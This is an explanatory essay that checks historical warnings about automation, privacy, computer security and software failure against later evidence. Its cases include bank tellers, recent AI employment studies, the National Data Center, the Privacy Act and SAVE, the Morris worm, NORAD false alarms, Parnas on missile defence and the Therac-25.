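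The two camps are also explaining partly different things. Acemoglu and Restrepo compare groups of workers with one another. Mishel and Bivens compare the median worker's pay with the output of the whole economy, some of which goes to executives and shareholders. Automation could explain most of the first gap and policy most of the second. The causes may also reinforce each other, since an employer who can threaten to automate a job has less reason to raise the pay for it. Autor lists trade, unions and the minimum wage among the other forces at work, and says it would be foolish to attribute the changes to a single cause. The 1960s warnings were therefore right about the direction of change in jobs, but less clearly right about the change in wages.

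### Why displacement did not become mass unemployment

Farming employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. Economists usually give four reasons why changes on that scale did not cause mass unemployment. Each reason depends on a condition that farm machinery met but AI might not.

**Lower prices and rising demand.** A machine reduces the labour in a product. Competition then pushes the price down, and customers buy more. Whether the trade ends up with more workers or fewer depends on which change is larger. The economist James Bessen (2015), in *Toil and Technology*, gives an extreme case. Power looms removed 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth during the nineteenth century, so output had to grow fifty-fold to keep the same number of weavers busy. The number of factory weaving jobs nevertheless rose. (Hand-loom weavers working at home did lose their trade.)

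When people already have enough of a product, such as food, they spend the savings on other things, and jobs appear there. Automating part of a job can also raise the value of the rest. Autor explains this using the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring theory, named after the rubber seal that failed on the space shuttle Challenger. If one bad step ruins the whole product, making the other steps more reliable makes it more worthwhile to do the remaining step well, and the person who does it can earn more.

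All of this depends on people still doing some of the work, either in the automated trade or wherever the savings are spent. A large enough rise in sales can make up for the jobs lost when machines do 98% of the work, but not when they do all of it. If machines could do the new work too, goods would still get cheaper, but the extra spending would pay for more machines instead of workers.

**New kinds of work.** Cars put stable hands out of work but created jobs in roadside motels and fast food. Desktop publishing displaced typographers but increased demand for graphic designers. New work helps workers only if they can learn it and are better or cheaper at it than machines, at least for a while. Learning can be slow. Bessen says factory wages stagnated for decades during the Industrial Revolution, until employers had standardised the skills and training.

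The condition would fail for most work if machines could learn new tasks as quickly as the tasks appeared. It has already weakened. In 2015, Autor listed identifying a bird from a glimpse and writing a persuasive paragraph among the tasks that people perform without being able to state the rules. AI systems now do both by learning from examples, so nobody has to write the rules down. Some work would remain regardless, because customers want a person to do it, but nobody knows how many people it could employ.

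Because of comparative advantage, it could still be profitable to employ people even if machines were better than them at everything. Suppose an hour of computing does as much work as ten clerks do in an hour. If computing is scarce, firms will save it for the tasks where it earns the most and hire clerks for the others. But if anyone can buy that hour of computing for $5, no employer will pay a clerk more than 50 cents an hour for the same work.

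People would therefore still have a comparative advantage in something even if machines could do all the new work, but this guarantees only that they could find work at some wage, which might be too low to live on. Horses could still pull things after 1910, but their owners stopped keeping them when the work was worth less than their feed. Autor writes that no economic law guarantees every adult a living on the basis of "sound mind and good character".

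**Slow diffusion.** When a technology spreads slowly from its first working example to general use, workers can adjust, provided jobs disappear no faster than people can retire or retrain. American farming shed about 0.4% of the workforce a year over the twentieth century, slowly enough for many farmers' children to take other jobs. If a career lasts forty years, roughly one worker in forty retires each year, so an occupation can shrink by 2.5% a year without anyone being dismissed.

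Even very capable machines could spread slowly, because firms have to reorganise before they can use them fully. But AI is software that runs on computers most offices already own, so it faces fewer physical obstacles than the tractor did. A delay also doesn't create jobs itself, so it helps workers only if they have other work to move into by the time it ends.

### Cash machines and bank tellers

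Economists often illustrate these mechanisms with American bank tellers. Banks introduced cash machines in the 1970s, and the number in the United States rose from about 100,000 in 1995 to 400,000 in 2010. The machines took over tellers' most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. Yet Autor estimates that the number of tellers rose from about 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010.

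In Bessen's figures, the number of tellers in an average urban branch fell from 20 to 13 between 1988 and 2004. This made branches cheaper, which encouraged banks to open more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by 43%. So for every 100 branches with 2,000 tellers in 1988, there were 143 branches with 1,859 tellers in 2004. The number of tellers fell by 7%, but it would have fallen by 35% if the number of branches had stayed the same. Saving every job would have required 54% more branches.

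These figures are slightly less favorable than the usual account. In the cities, demand made up for most, but not all, of the lost jobs. Part of the growth in branches came from deregulation, which was unrelated to cash machines. Tellers who stayed spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards.

The usual story also stops around 2010. A federal survey, *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2007*, counted 607,960 tellers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 339,200 in 2025, a fall of 44%, and projects 294,500 by 2035. Full-time tellers, a narrower group, fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 163,000 in 2023, then rose to 183,000 in 2025, according to the St. Louis Fed's FRED series *Employed full time* (2026). The Burning Glass Institute's *The Case of the Vanishing Teller* reports a smaller fall of nearly 30% since 2010, but finds that job advertisements dropped by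 almost two-thirds.

The essayist David Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the loss of teller jobs to mobile banking. Cash machines replaced part of a teller's work inside the branch, but phones gave customers little reason to go there. Oks thinks that technology usually removes jobs when someone finds a new way to provide the service, and that machines which only take over tasks within the old method leave many others for people to do.

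The branch figures support him, with a qualification. The Richmond Fed, part of the US central bank, reports that the country had more than 90,000 bank branches at the 2010 peak and has since lost roughly 20,000, or about 22%. The number of tellers fell by about 38% between 2010 and 2025, starting from Autor's figure of 550,000. Branch closures alone would account for a little over half of that fall, so the remaining branches must also have cut staff. Mobile banking could have caused both, since the Bureau expects fewer customers to visit the counter as more of them deposit cheques by phone. But it also expects the older kind of automation to continue, with better cash machines and video kiosks reducing the number of tellers per branch.

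Anyone who predicted in the 1970s that cash machines would wipe out tellers was wrong for more than thirty years. A different technology caused most of the later decline in teller jobs, so the decline doesn't show that the prediction was right but early. It does undermine the use of tellers as proof that automation leaves an occupation intact, because their jobs depended on customers needing branches.

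The decline in teller jobs did not cause mass unemployment either. Between 2007 and 2025 the country lost about 15,000 teller jobs a year, very few for an economy its size. The Bureau still expects about 26,800 openings a year as tellers retire or change jobs. The danger to overall employment would come from many occupations declining at once.

### AI and employment since 2022

The release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 began a new test of these mechanisms. So far total employment has held up, but young people have become less likely to work in occupations where AI can do most of the tasks.

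The most current large American study is *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* by Dominski, Boes and Lee (2025), revised in November 2026 with data to June of that year. They split the tasks of nearly 900 occupations into 99,157 smaller pieces and had language models rate how much of each piece AI could do at four stages, from before chatbots to the AI agents of 2026. They then compared occupations by how much AI's abilities had grown. Over three years, the occupations where those abilities grew more did not lose employment overall, and their unemployment did not rise.

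The number of workers under 30 fell by about 8% for each 12 points of growth on a 100-point scale, where 12 points is roughly the difference between an average office job and an average computing job. The fall came mainly from young people without degrees in office and customer-service work. Programmers and other technical workers, who have had most of the public attention, accounted for little of it. Unemployment among young workers in these occupations did not rise, so employers were probably hiring fewer beginners rather than dismissing people. Graduates aged 30 to 49 gained full-time jobs in the same occupations.

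Payroll records support the same conclusion. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell relative to other workers. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that they estimated the relative decline at 13% after allowing for shocks to individual firms. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) gives a later figure of 16%. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or rose.

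Researchers still dispute whether AI caused the decline. Technology firms began to shrink in late 2022, after heavy hiring in the pandemic and a sharp rise in interest rates. Some researchers find that the market for jobs exposed to AI was weakening before ChatGPT existed, and others blame remote work. Dominski and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation. When they controlled for how common remote work already was in each occupation and how much that had changed, the decline among young workers shrank by up to half. They found no similar pattern between 2017 and 2022, which makes a long-running trend less likely, but they do not claim to have shown that AI was the cause.

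Evidence from outside the United States is weaker still. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a Danish study that found no link between AI and overall employment, and a British one that found that firms more exposed to AI slowed hiring, especially of juniors. Dominski and colleagues list three studies of Nordic records that found little effect on young workers. If AI were the main cause of the American decline, similar countries using the same tools should show a larger decline than these studies found, unless their firms have been slower to adopt the tools or their labour laws delay the effect.

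The older mechanisms still appear to be working. The International AI Safety Report also describes research on freelancers that found demand for writing and translation fell sharply after ChatGPT's release, while demand for machine-learning programming rose by 24%. According to Rainey, investment in AI helped manufacturers add 13,000 jobs in November 2026. But in both cases people still had to do the new work, and most of these studies cover AI that could do only part of a job. Dominski and colleagues date the wide use of AI agents at work to January 2026, so even their data include only six months of it. They estimated the fall among young workers at 3% to 5% for three-year periods ending in 2025 and about 8% for those ending in 2026.

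## Warnings about computer files and privacy

In 1965, while the government's commission on automation was still at work, a group of economists who wanted better statistics accidentally set off a second alarm. *Statistical Déjà Vu* (Kraus, 2013) traces the dispute to a committee of the Social Science Research Council, an American scholarly body. The committee found that 20 federal agencies held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punched cards and 30,000 computer tapes. Researchers had trouble even finding out what data existed, so the committee proposed a national data center to preserve the files and open them to scholars.

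### The National Data Center

The Bureau of the Budget, which oversaw federal statistics, hired a consultant, Edgar Dunn, to study the idea. His December 1965 report emphasised linking files more than storing them, so that a researcher could see, for example, how people's schooling related to their earnings. The Legislative Reference Service, which did research for Congress, listed consumer behaviour, business, taxation and foreign trade among the subjects the plan would cover. A task force under the economist Carl Kaysen endorsed the plan in October 1966.

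The planners said they wanted totals and averages, not information about particular people. But to match a tax record with a census record, a computer has to be able to tell that both belong to the same person. Kaysen told senators in 1967 that the center would have to identify individuals somehow, probably by Social Security number, according to a judge's account in *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2026). The center could use the same matching to put together a file on one citizen.

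Two congressional subcommittees held hearings in the summer of 1966, and the planners could not explain what would stop their center from becoming a collection of dossiers. Dunn later called his neglect of privacy "a gigantic oversight". Cornelius Gallagher, who chaired the House hearings, accepted that the planners meant well. He worried about what the center would turn into as officials pressed to add more information, and he named five dangers:

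- errors in the data
- distortion by faulty machines
- misuse by the staff
- misuse by outsiders with remote access
- breaches of the confidentiality rules

Newspapers were less measured, and several compared the center to Big Brother.

In 1967 the Bureau backed down and promised that the center would hold only summaries and samples. It drafted a bill but never sent it to Congress. In 1968 it told Gallagher that other work came first, and his subcommittee recommended postponing the center until its planners had worked out how to protect privacy. By 1970 the Bureau's successor had stopped working on the center.

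The plan was stopped mainly by political opposition, but it also had technical problems. In January 1967 the Census Bureau said that the state of the records and of computers made it impossible to match most government statistical files and very costly to match the others. Even if Gallagher had not stopped the project, it might have disappointed its sponsors, at least for some years.

Agencies continued to collect personal data. A Senate survey begun in 1966 counted more than 3 billion records on individuals in federal files. Look magazine argued in 1968 that a national data center existed in practice because agencies could already match one another's data.

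### Packard, Westin and Miller

*The Great Society, Data Privacy, and the Law of Unintended Consequences* (2022) counts three books among the most influential of the period: Vance Packard's *The Naked Society* (1964), Alan Westin's *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) and Arthur Miller's *The Assault on Privacy* (1971).

Packard warned that employers, investigators, marketers and officials were watching people more closely. He said at Gallagher's hearings that an American Big Brother might be "a relentless bureaucrat obsessed with efficiency" rather than someone greedy for power.

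Westin, a professor of public law, defined privacy as people's claim to decide when, how and how much others learn about them. He warned of "data surveillance", in which an organisation keeps track of people through the records they leave behind, without having to follow them.

Miller, a law professor, was the most specific of the three. He summarised his case in a 1971 lecture, which appears in the Domestic Council Committee on the Right of Privacy's *Privacy, A Public Concern*. It contains at least five claims that later events can test:

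1. An identification number given at birth could tie together a person's tax, bank, school and medical records in a "womb-to-tomb dossier".
2. Once organisations could process more answers cheaply, they would ask more intrusive questions, perhaps including where people had been and with whom.
3. Airlines, hotels and car-hire firms were already recording their customers' movements, and these records would reveal a great deal when somebody combined them.
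4. Central files would attract intruders. Even if a computer was harder to get into than a filing cabinet, it held so much that each secret could cost less to steal.
5. People who knew that someone kept a file on them would become less willing to speak out or protest.

A recent example supported the fifth claim. In 1970 Americans learned that Army intelligence units were keeping files on lawful political activity, including the activities of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People and the American Civil Liberties Union.

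Miller thought computer files were useful and that it would be foolish to ban them because someone might abuse them. He wanted strict limits on what organisations could collect, and probably a new agency to enforce those limits. He also said that if he sounded slightly alarmist, it was because he wanted to counteract complacency. This makes the accuracy of his warnings harder to judge, because they may be stronger than what he actually expected.

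### What the field study found

Westin then directed a three-year study for the National Academy of Sciences on whether the fears were coming true. He and the sociologist Michael Baker wrote it up as *Databanks in a Free Society* (1972). The study's advisory group included Miller and Gallagher, as well as Dunn and Richard Ruggles, the economist who had chaired the committee that first proposed the data center.

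The staff visited 55 organisations with advanced computer systems and received survey replies from more than 1,500 others. The book profiles 14 of the 55, including the Social Security Administration, the FBI's National Crime Information Center, the Kansas City police and Bank of America. For each, the researchers compared record-keeping before and after computers arrived.

Critics had predicted that computers would lead organisations to collect more intrusive information, merge separate files and share them more widely. Westin and Baker found that this was not yet happening in the overwhelming majority of the organisations they visited. Managers had mostly kept the rules they had used for paper, and computers had not changed whether people could see and correct their files. Organisations still kept their most sensitive information on paper. Attempts at "total" consolidation of files had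 failed for technical and organisational reasons.

Westin and Baker blamed the public's misunderstanding partly on managers who exaggerated what their systems could do, and partly on writers who had not checked. They thought the misunderstanding was dangerous because people who believed they had already lost their privacy might stop defending it.

The finding is fairly strong for its date because the sample covered the most advanced users, among whom any transformation of record-keeping should have shown up. However, site visits depend on cooperation, so they are a poor way to discover secret files like those the Army had kept. The study also reported that computers let organisations keep fuller and more current records, answer queries faster and exchange data over larger networks. Computers had also made possible some large databases that nobody could have run on paper. Westin and Baker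 expected data-sharing to become easier and called 1973 to 1978 a critical period for setting legal limits.

### The 1973 principles and the Privacy Act

The government was conducting its own inquiry through the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Automated Personal Data Systems. The committee's 1973 report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code of "fair information practice" based on five principles. Congress wrote a version of each principle into the Privacy Act of 1974.

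| Principle in the 1973 report | Rule in the 1974 Act |
|---|---|
| No organisation should keep a secret system of personal records | Agencies must publish a notice describing each system |
| People should be able to find out what their record contains and how others use it | People can ask to see their own records |
| Nobody should use information for a new purpose without the person's consent | Agencies may not disclose a record without consent, with exceptions |
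| People should be able to correct their record | People can ask an agency to amend errors |
| Record-keepers should make sure that data are reliable and guard against misuse | Agencies must keep records accurate, relevant, timely and complete enough to be fair, and protect them |

The third rule has a large exception. An agency may disclose a record for a "routine use", meaning a use compatible with the purpose for which it collected the information, and officials can interpret "compatible" broadly.

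The advisory committee also opposed making the Social Security number a universal identifier, because some 4.2 million people had more than one number and because Americans had never debated the idea. With some exceptions, the Act lets people refuse to give a government agency their number without losing a right or benefit.

The law was narrower than some of its supporters had wanted. The original bill, as described in *Senate Report No. 93-1183*, would have set up a Federal Privacy Board to oversee federal, state and local governments and "other organizations". The final Act did not create the board and applied mainly to federal agencies. A separate 1970 law already covered credit bureaus, but most other companies faced few legal limits on how they used personal data.

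### What happened later

**Data brokers.** Companies built much of what Miller had described. The Federal Trade Commission studied nine data brokers, firms that buy, combine and sell personal information, and reported in 2014 that one of them held 3,000 data segments on nearly every American consumer. Bassney and Clemens (2023), in *When the State Chooses Not to See*, argue that others filled the gap left by the absence of a national data center. If they are right, the 1966 campaign had more influence on who held the files than on whether the files were kept.

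In 2015 the US government's personnel office disclosed that intruders had taken background-check records on 21.5 million people. A 2017 breach at the credit bureau Equifax exposed data on about 147 million. Both breaches fit Miller's reasoning about the value of a central file, whatever technical weakness let the intruders in.

**The 2013 disclosures.** Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The records showed who had called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. Miller had warned in The Atlantic in 1967 that a central computer might become the heart of a government surveillance system. Government Executive's *When the Government Wanted a Database of Everyone's IQ* (2014) discusses his article alongside the vast data center that opened in Utah almost 50 years later. But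 the phone companies had created the call records for their own purposes, and the government only had to demand copies. The program was also secret, contrary to the first principle of 1973.

**Linking federal databases.** In March 2025 President Trump signed an order on "Eliminating Information Silos", one of several orders promoting data-sharing listed in Privacy Security Academy's *Data DOGE Danger* (2026). Its stated aim was to stop waste, fraud and abuse, much as Packard would have expected. *Resisting the Menace of Federal Data Consolidation* (Schwartz and Trujillo, 2026) was written for a digital-rights group that opposes the data-sharing effort and calls it unlawful. It describes the effort as beginning with DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting team, and moving on to agencies sharing data with immigration enforcement.

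The clearest case is SAVE, which the government created in 1986 to check the immigration status of benefit applicants. In May 2025 the Department of Homeland Security connected it to Social Security records, which cover citizens born in the United States, and let states search for many people at once. The Supreme Court's *Department of Homeland Security v. League of Women Voters* (2026) describes how a voter check works. A state uploads a voter's name, date of birth and full or partial Social Security number. SAVE passes these to the Social Security Administration, which looks for a match and sends Homeland Security the person's full number and citizenship status. SAVE then tells the state that the voter is a citizen or asks for more information. If it still cannot confirm citizenship, the state must ask the voter for proof.

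NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026) reports that states ran tens of millions of voter records through the new version and that it wrongly flagged some citizens. Some of them lost their voter registrations. In June 2026 a federal judge ruled that the changes broke the Privacy Act, among other laws, and struck them down. Homeland Security had launched the system without first publishing the notice that the Act requires. The government argued that the groups suing had no standing and that Congress had authorised the sharing. In September the Supreme Court allowed officials to use the system for now, by a vote of six to three, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court allows Trump administration to use SAVE database to check voter* (2026).

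SAVE closely follows the pattern Gallagher feared, in which a system with a limited purpose gains new data and uses. Its data also contained errors, the first danger on his list.

### Failed, averted or early

The 1972 study is good evidence against the warnings if they meant that computers were already changing how much organisations knew about people. It provides little evidence about what would happen once storage and matching became cheap. A reader who dismissed Miller in 1972 would have been right for several years, largely because the machines were expensive and limited. Warnings about the misuse of AI could look wrong for a time for the same reason.

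The argument that law averted the harm is strongest for a single federal database. Opposition in Congress stopped the National Data Center, and the district court traces the Privacy Act directly to that fight. Half a century later, a judge struck down the linked version of SAVE under the Act. But the Act cannot explain why Westin and Baker found so little change in 1972, two years before it passed. It also did not stop agencies from comparing their files. In 1988 Congress passed another law to regulate this "computer matching". That law required written agreements and stated that nothing in it authorised a national data bank. The Privacy Act probably made linking slower and easier to challenge in court, and its protection now depends partly on how the SAVE case ends.

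Most of Miller's claims are best described as early. Organisations ask for more information, firms combine records of people's movements and purchases, and intruders target central files. These harms arrived decades after 1971, in roughly the form he described, although he worried mainly about government, and much of the data ended up with companies. His warning about a dossier tied to a birth number came only partly true. Americans have no single official file, but much of the record linking he feared is done with Social Security numbers.

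### The sceptic's case

A sceptic can accept all of this and still deny that the predicted harm occurred. People carry phones, pay by card and join social networks, knowing at least roughly that companies collect their data, and most seem to think the convenience is worth it. Data Center Dynamics' *Fifty years of privacy fear* quotes a version of this argument from the computer industry, that consumers are sophisticated enough to accept the trade, and remarks that the industry would be expected to say so. The argument is still reasonable for services people can refuse. It is much weaker for credit files and Social Security records, which few adults can avoid, and it doesn't apply to the phone-records programme, because people didn't know about it and so couldn't agree to it.

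The sceptic has a stronger argument against Miller's fifth claim. Governments and companies in democracies now hold far more information on citizens than he imagined, but citizens still protest, organise and vote governments out. These countries have not fallen into the general conformity and repression that many people feared in the 1960s. Less visible effects are harder to rule out, because people who decide not to attend a meeting or sign a petition leave no record of that decision.

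The files have also rarely been held by a government determined to use them against its opponents. In a sermon in September 1966, Canon Michael Hamilton of Washington Cathedral asked what would happen if the data center came under the control of a tyrant, who could remove its safeguards. He still thought the country should go ahead with it, cautiously. Decades of mostly lawful government are weak evidence about rule by a tyrant, so it is fairest to call the question of repression undecided, though the prediction of widespread conformity looks wrong so far.

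## Warnings about insecure and faulty computers

Cornelius Gallagher listed faulty machines and outsiders with remote access among the dangers of a national data center, and engineers were starting to worry about both. Their warnings are easier to judge than the ones about privacy, because people usually investigate break-ins and accidents.

### Open and closed systems

Until the mid-1960s, an organisation could protect its computer by locking the machine room. Then computers began to serve many people at once, through terminals that could be miles away. In April 1967, Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the US military, told a conference that deliberate attempts to break into military systems "must be anticipated" (*Security and Privacy in Computer Systems*, Ware 1967). He expected attacks on business and personal files too, because the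 incentives would grow as more data was stored. He had no attacks to report, and asked his audience to assume that the problem existed "at least in principle if not in fact".

Ware argued, partly on economic grounds, that outsiders would spend on attacking a system, and owners on protecting it, according to what the information was worth to each of them. The armed forces also had laws, security clearances and discipline to help protect their computers, while the users of a commercial network might answer to no common authority. He suspected that owners of private data would settle for fairly simple protection against the threats they could see.

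In October 1967 the Defense Department set up a task force with Ware as chairman. Its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (Defense Science Board, 1970), distinguishes closed systems from open ones. In a closed system, every user has a clearance and works at a guarded terminal on a protected line. The task force thought existing technology could make such a system acceptably secure. In an open system, some users have no clearance and nobody guards their terminals or lines. Existing technology could not make an open system secure, and the task force advised against putting sensitive information in one unless the owner could accept a significant risk of a leak.

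One of their reasons still applies. An operating system, the software that runs the machine and keeps its users separate from one another, is too large for anyone to test under every combination of conditions it might meet. A rare combination may therefore open a security gap that the system's designers did not foresee.

The task force wanted industry and other agencies to read its report, *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, but it stayed classified for nine years, as Ware (2000) recalled when RAND put it online. A second panel, working for the Air Force through the consultant James Anderson's company, said in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) that the report "did not have the impact intended" and might even have done harm, because it listed safeguards that were necessary but not sufficient to make a system secure.

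The Air Force panel was more pessimistic than Ware's task force. Manufacturers had designed their systems to contain accidents and dismissed the idea that a customer might attack the machine on purpose. The panel saw little chance of adding security to such a system afterwards. Its best evidence was the record of "tiger teams", testers who tried to break into systems to show their weaknesses and who, as far as the panel knew, had always succeeded.

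Anderson cautioned that these tests could show that a system was insecure but not that it was secure. Other flaws may remain after the owner repairs the ones a team found, and a team may fail to get into a system that is insecure. Testing could therefore confirm the warning, but neither repairs nor a failed attempt could show that it no longer applied.

The two reports are not independent. Three of the Air Force panel's ten members, including Anderson and the chairman, Edward Glaser, had served on Ware's task force, and the panel was asking the Air Force to pay for research in its members' field. This matters less because they offered evidence from break-ins as well as opinions, and whether a break-in works does not depend on who gains from reporting it. Karger and Schell, who had tested a leading system for the Air Force in the 1970s, concluded in *Thirty Years Later* (2002) that their predictions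 about malicious software had all come true, though they were assessing their own work.

### The Morris worm

On the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer across the Internet, then a research network of about 60,000 machines. It got in through flaws in common software, easily guessed passwords, and arrangements that let users move between machines without a password. The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reconstructed the episode in *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989). The first reports came at about 9 p.m., and by early morning the program had reached thousands of machines. University experts cleared it from most sites within two days. It destroyed no files, but it made so many copies of itself that some computers could do nothing else.

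The figure of 6,000 infected computers, which most accounts of the worm give, has a weak basis. Someone at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated that 10% of the machines there were infected, and the press figure reportedly came from applying that share to the whole Internet, although the share of vulnerable machines varied by site. A Harvard researcher who questioned users over the network put the total at 1,000 to 3,000, or roughly 2% to 5% of the Internet's machines. *A Failure to Learn from the Past*, Eugene Spafford's 2003 review of the episode, gives 3,000 to 6,000.

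Estimates of the cost are even rougher. The Harvard researcher suggested between $100,000 and $10 million. The low end must be too low, because two government laboratories estimated their own combined losses at $172,500.

The worm fits the earlier warnings well. The Internet was the kind of open system the 1970 task force had called impossible to secure. Its users had accepted weak protection for convenience, as Ware had expected people with private data to do. Classified military systems escaped the worm because their owners kept them physically separate from the network.

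The event was milder than predicted. Ware had been thinking of spies and industrial rivals, but the culprit was a student, and the damage was temporary. Experts told GAO, however, that a few changes to the program would have let it erase files, or alter them unnoticed for weeks. The worm therefore confirmed how easily someone could get into an open system, but it was poor evidence of how much harm intruders would do. The thefts of personnel and credit records in the 2010s are better evidence of that.

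More than a month after the worm proved the danger was real, several manufacturers reportedly still had not supplied fixes for the flaws it used. Emergency response centres opened, but 15 years later Spafford found that people were still debating some of the same issues and that programmers had made one of the same kinds of mistake hundreds more times. The security warnings were right, and acting on them earlier would probably have prevented a lot of trouble.

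### False missile warnings, 1979 and 1980

On 9 November 1979, displays at NORAD, the American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. Nobody had attacked NORAD's computers, but data from a simulated attack had got into the live warning system.

The defence secretary, Harold Brown, explained the alarm to President Carter in a memo attached to William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). Within a minute, officers at two other command centres noticed that something was wrong. The NORAD display showed more than 200 missiles launched from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and had detected none, and the warning satellites had detected no launches. The officers decided in under six minutes that the attack was not real. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD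 had meanwhile launched ten fighters and that the president's flying command post had taken off without him.

Brown told Carter that such an incident could not happen again, because nobody would be allowed to connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. He was right about that fault, but seven months later a different one caused a similar alarm.

On 3 June 1980 the screens at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles and then a large number. Brzezinski (1980), Carter's national security adviser, circulated a fact sheet saying bomber crews had gone to their aircraft and started the engines. A command aircraft in the Pacific took off. The sensors again showed no launches, and nobody yet knew the cause. On 6 June almost the same false data appeared and some crews started their engines again, according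 to the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980).

Engineers eventually traced the June alarms to the routine messages that NORAD's computers sent to other command posts. These normally reported "000" missiles, but a fault had turned some of the zeros into twos. The suspected cause was a 46-cent chip. According to the National Security Archive, Brown told Carter that NORAD could not get the chip to fail again in tests. In 1985 testimony to Congress, GAO nonetheless blamed the chip, along with lax test procedures, and said the fixes had cost more than $16 million.

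The design of the messages was a more important cause than the chip. Any small fault that changed a digit could raise an alarm if the computer didn't check the message before sending it. NORAD later changed the format, added error checks, and built a separate site for testing software.

GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) says that the auditors had been criticising the command's scattered computer management, unsuitable machines and unreliable electricity since 1978. Those criticisms fairly described a programme in trouble, and GAO deserves some credit for warning of a failure, but it did not predict that test data would reach the live screens.

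Brown thought the episodes showed that human safeguards worked. He told Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on a false alert. GAO was less reassured in 1985, and said that American forces had come close to acting prematurely.

Between October 1979 and June 1980, senior officers held emergency conferences about five apparent threats. Computer faults caused three, a falling rocket body caused another, and a Soviet training launch caused the fifth. The officers judged all five correctly, but this is a short record. If they had a one in ten chance of misjudging each alarm, they would still have had a 59% chance of getting all five right. The better reason for confidence is that they could check the computer against sensors that did not depend on it.

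Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, doubts that American checks would always have been enough. If the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time, or if the two countries had been in a crisis, the officers might have been more willing to believe what their screens showed. The checks also did nothing to reassure Soviet officers who saw American forces go on alert. When journalists asked whether that could start a chain reaction, a Pentagon official said he hoped the Soviet side had safeguards as good as his own.

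### Parnas and missile defence

Officers watching for an attack had a few minutes to question a computer's warning, but a system that shot missiles down would have to leave most of that judgement to software. In June 1985 David Parnas, a software engineer who had worked for years on the Navy's aircraft programs, resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He gave his reasons in short essays published that year as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*.

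Parnas first argued that the programmers could not know what decoys their software would have to tell from warheads, because the Soviet Union would design the decoys and could change them. He also argued that software is harder to test than a bridge. An engineer can test a bridge with a few loads, because a slightly heavier load usually has only a slightly larger effect. A program has an enormous number of separate states, and one wrong character can make it fail completely in a state that nobody tried. Engineers therefore find many of the serious faults in large military programs only once the programs are in use. But nobody can rehearse a full nuclear attack, and a real one would be over before anyone could repair the software.

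He concluded that nobody could ever have good grounds to trust the shield. He did not need to show that it would fail, because the United States could not give up its missiles if it didn't trust the shield, and the Soviet Union would have to build more missiles in case it worked.

The panel he had left replied in December 1985. It agreed that earlier plans had treated software as an afterthought, but thought the problem could be solved if designers avoided tight central control. Many battle stations would each act largely alone, so engineers could test a few and infer how the rest would behave. Other defenders pointed to the telephone network, a vast and reliable computer system. Some added that an imperfect shield would still deter an attack, because attackers could not know which missiles would get through. This last argument is the strongest, but an imperfect shield would not fulfill Reagan's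 original promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete.

Parnas answered that stations that relied on the same software and data would not be independent. AT&T's long-distance telephone network later failed in this way in January 1990, when a fault in the software its exchanges shared made them disable one another. About half the calls on the network failed for nine hours, even though engineers had tested the system carefully and customers used it every day.

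Another failure occurred in February 1991, during the Gulf War, when a Patriot missile battery in Saudi Arabia did not intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers. The battery's timekeeping error grew the longer it ran, and it had been running for about 100 hours, far longer than its designers had expected. Both failures support Parnas's premise that faults survive until real use exposes them, but neither proves his conclusion about a shield against thousands of warheads.

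Nobody has tested Parnas's conclusion directly. The Soviet Union collapsed, costs were high, and the US government ended the programme in 1993 without building the full shield. The United States later installed a few dozen interceptors to stop a small attack and has tested them against targets it chose. That is a much easier task, so it remains undecided whether Parnas was right.

### The Therac-25

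In 1993, Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published the most thorough investigation of a software accident of the period. They studied the Therac-25, a Canadian machine that treated cancer with electrons or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave six patients massive overdoses, and three died of their injuries.

The radiation therapy machines that preceded the Therac-25 had hardware locks that stopped the beam if the settings were dangerous. Atomic Energy of Canada Limited left much of that job to software in its Therac-25. The company's 1983 safety analysis did not consider programming errors as a possible cause of accidents.

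Leveson and Turner traced two radiation overdoses at a hospital in Tyler, Texas, to the speed of an experienced operator. She had typed the code for X-rays by mistake, then changed it to electrons. X-ray treatment needs a far stronger beam, which the machine weakens by putting a metal target in its path. If she finished the correction within about eight seconds, the software could miss part of the change, and the machine would fire the strong beam with no target in the way. The screen showed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain. Operators saw minor errors many times a day, so she pressed the key to continue.

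The hospital's physicist and the operator worked out the cause by practising until they could type fast enough to reproduce the fault, which the manufacturer had failed to do. A later overdose, in Yakima, Washington, came from a different mistake. A counter in the program returned to zero on every 256th pass, and each time it did, the software skipped a safety check.

This was a missed danger, a harm for which warnings were absent, weak or ignored. After an accident in Ontario in July 1985, the manufacturer suspected a faulty switch. It could not reproduce the failure, but it replaced the switch and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. It then told worried hospitals that overdoses were impossible. NORAD had also blamed a chip that did not fail again in tests, but it changed the messages and the checks as well as the chip.

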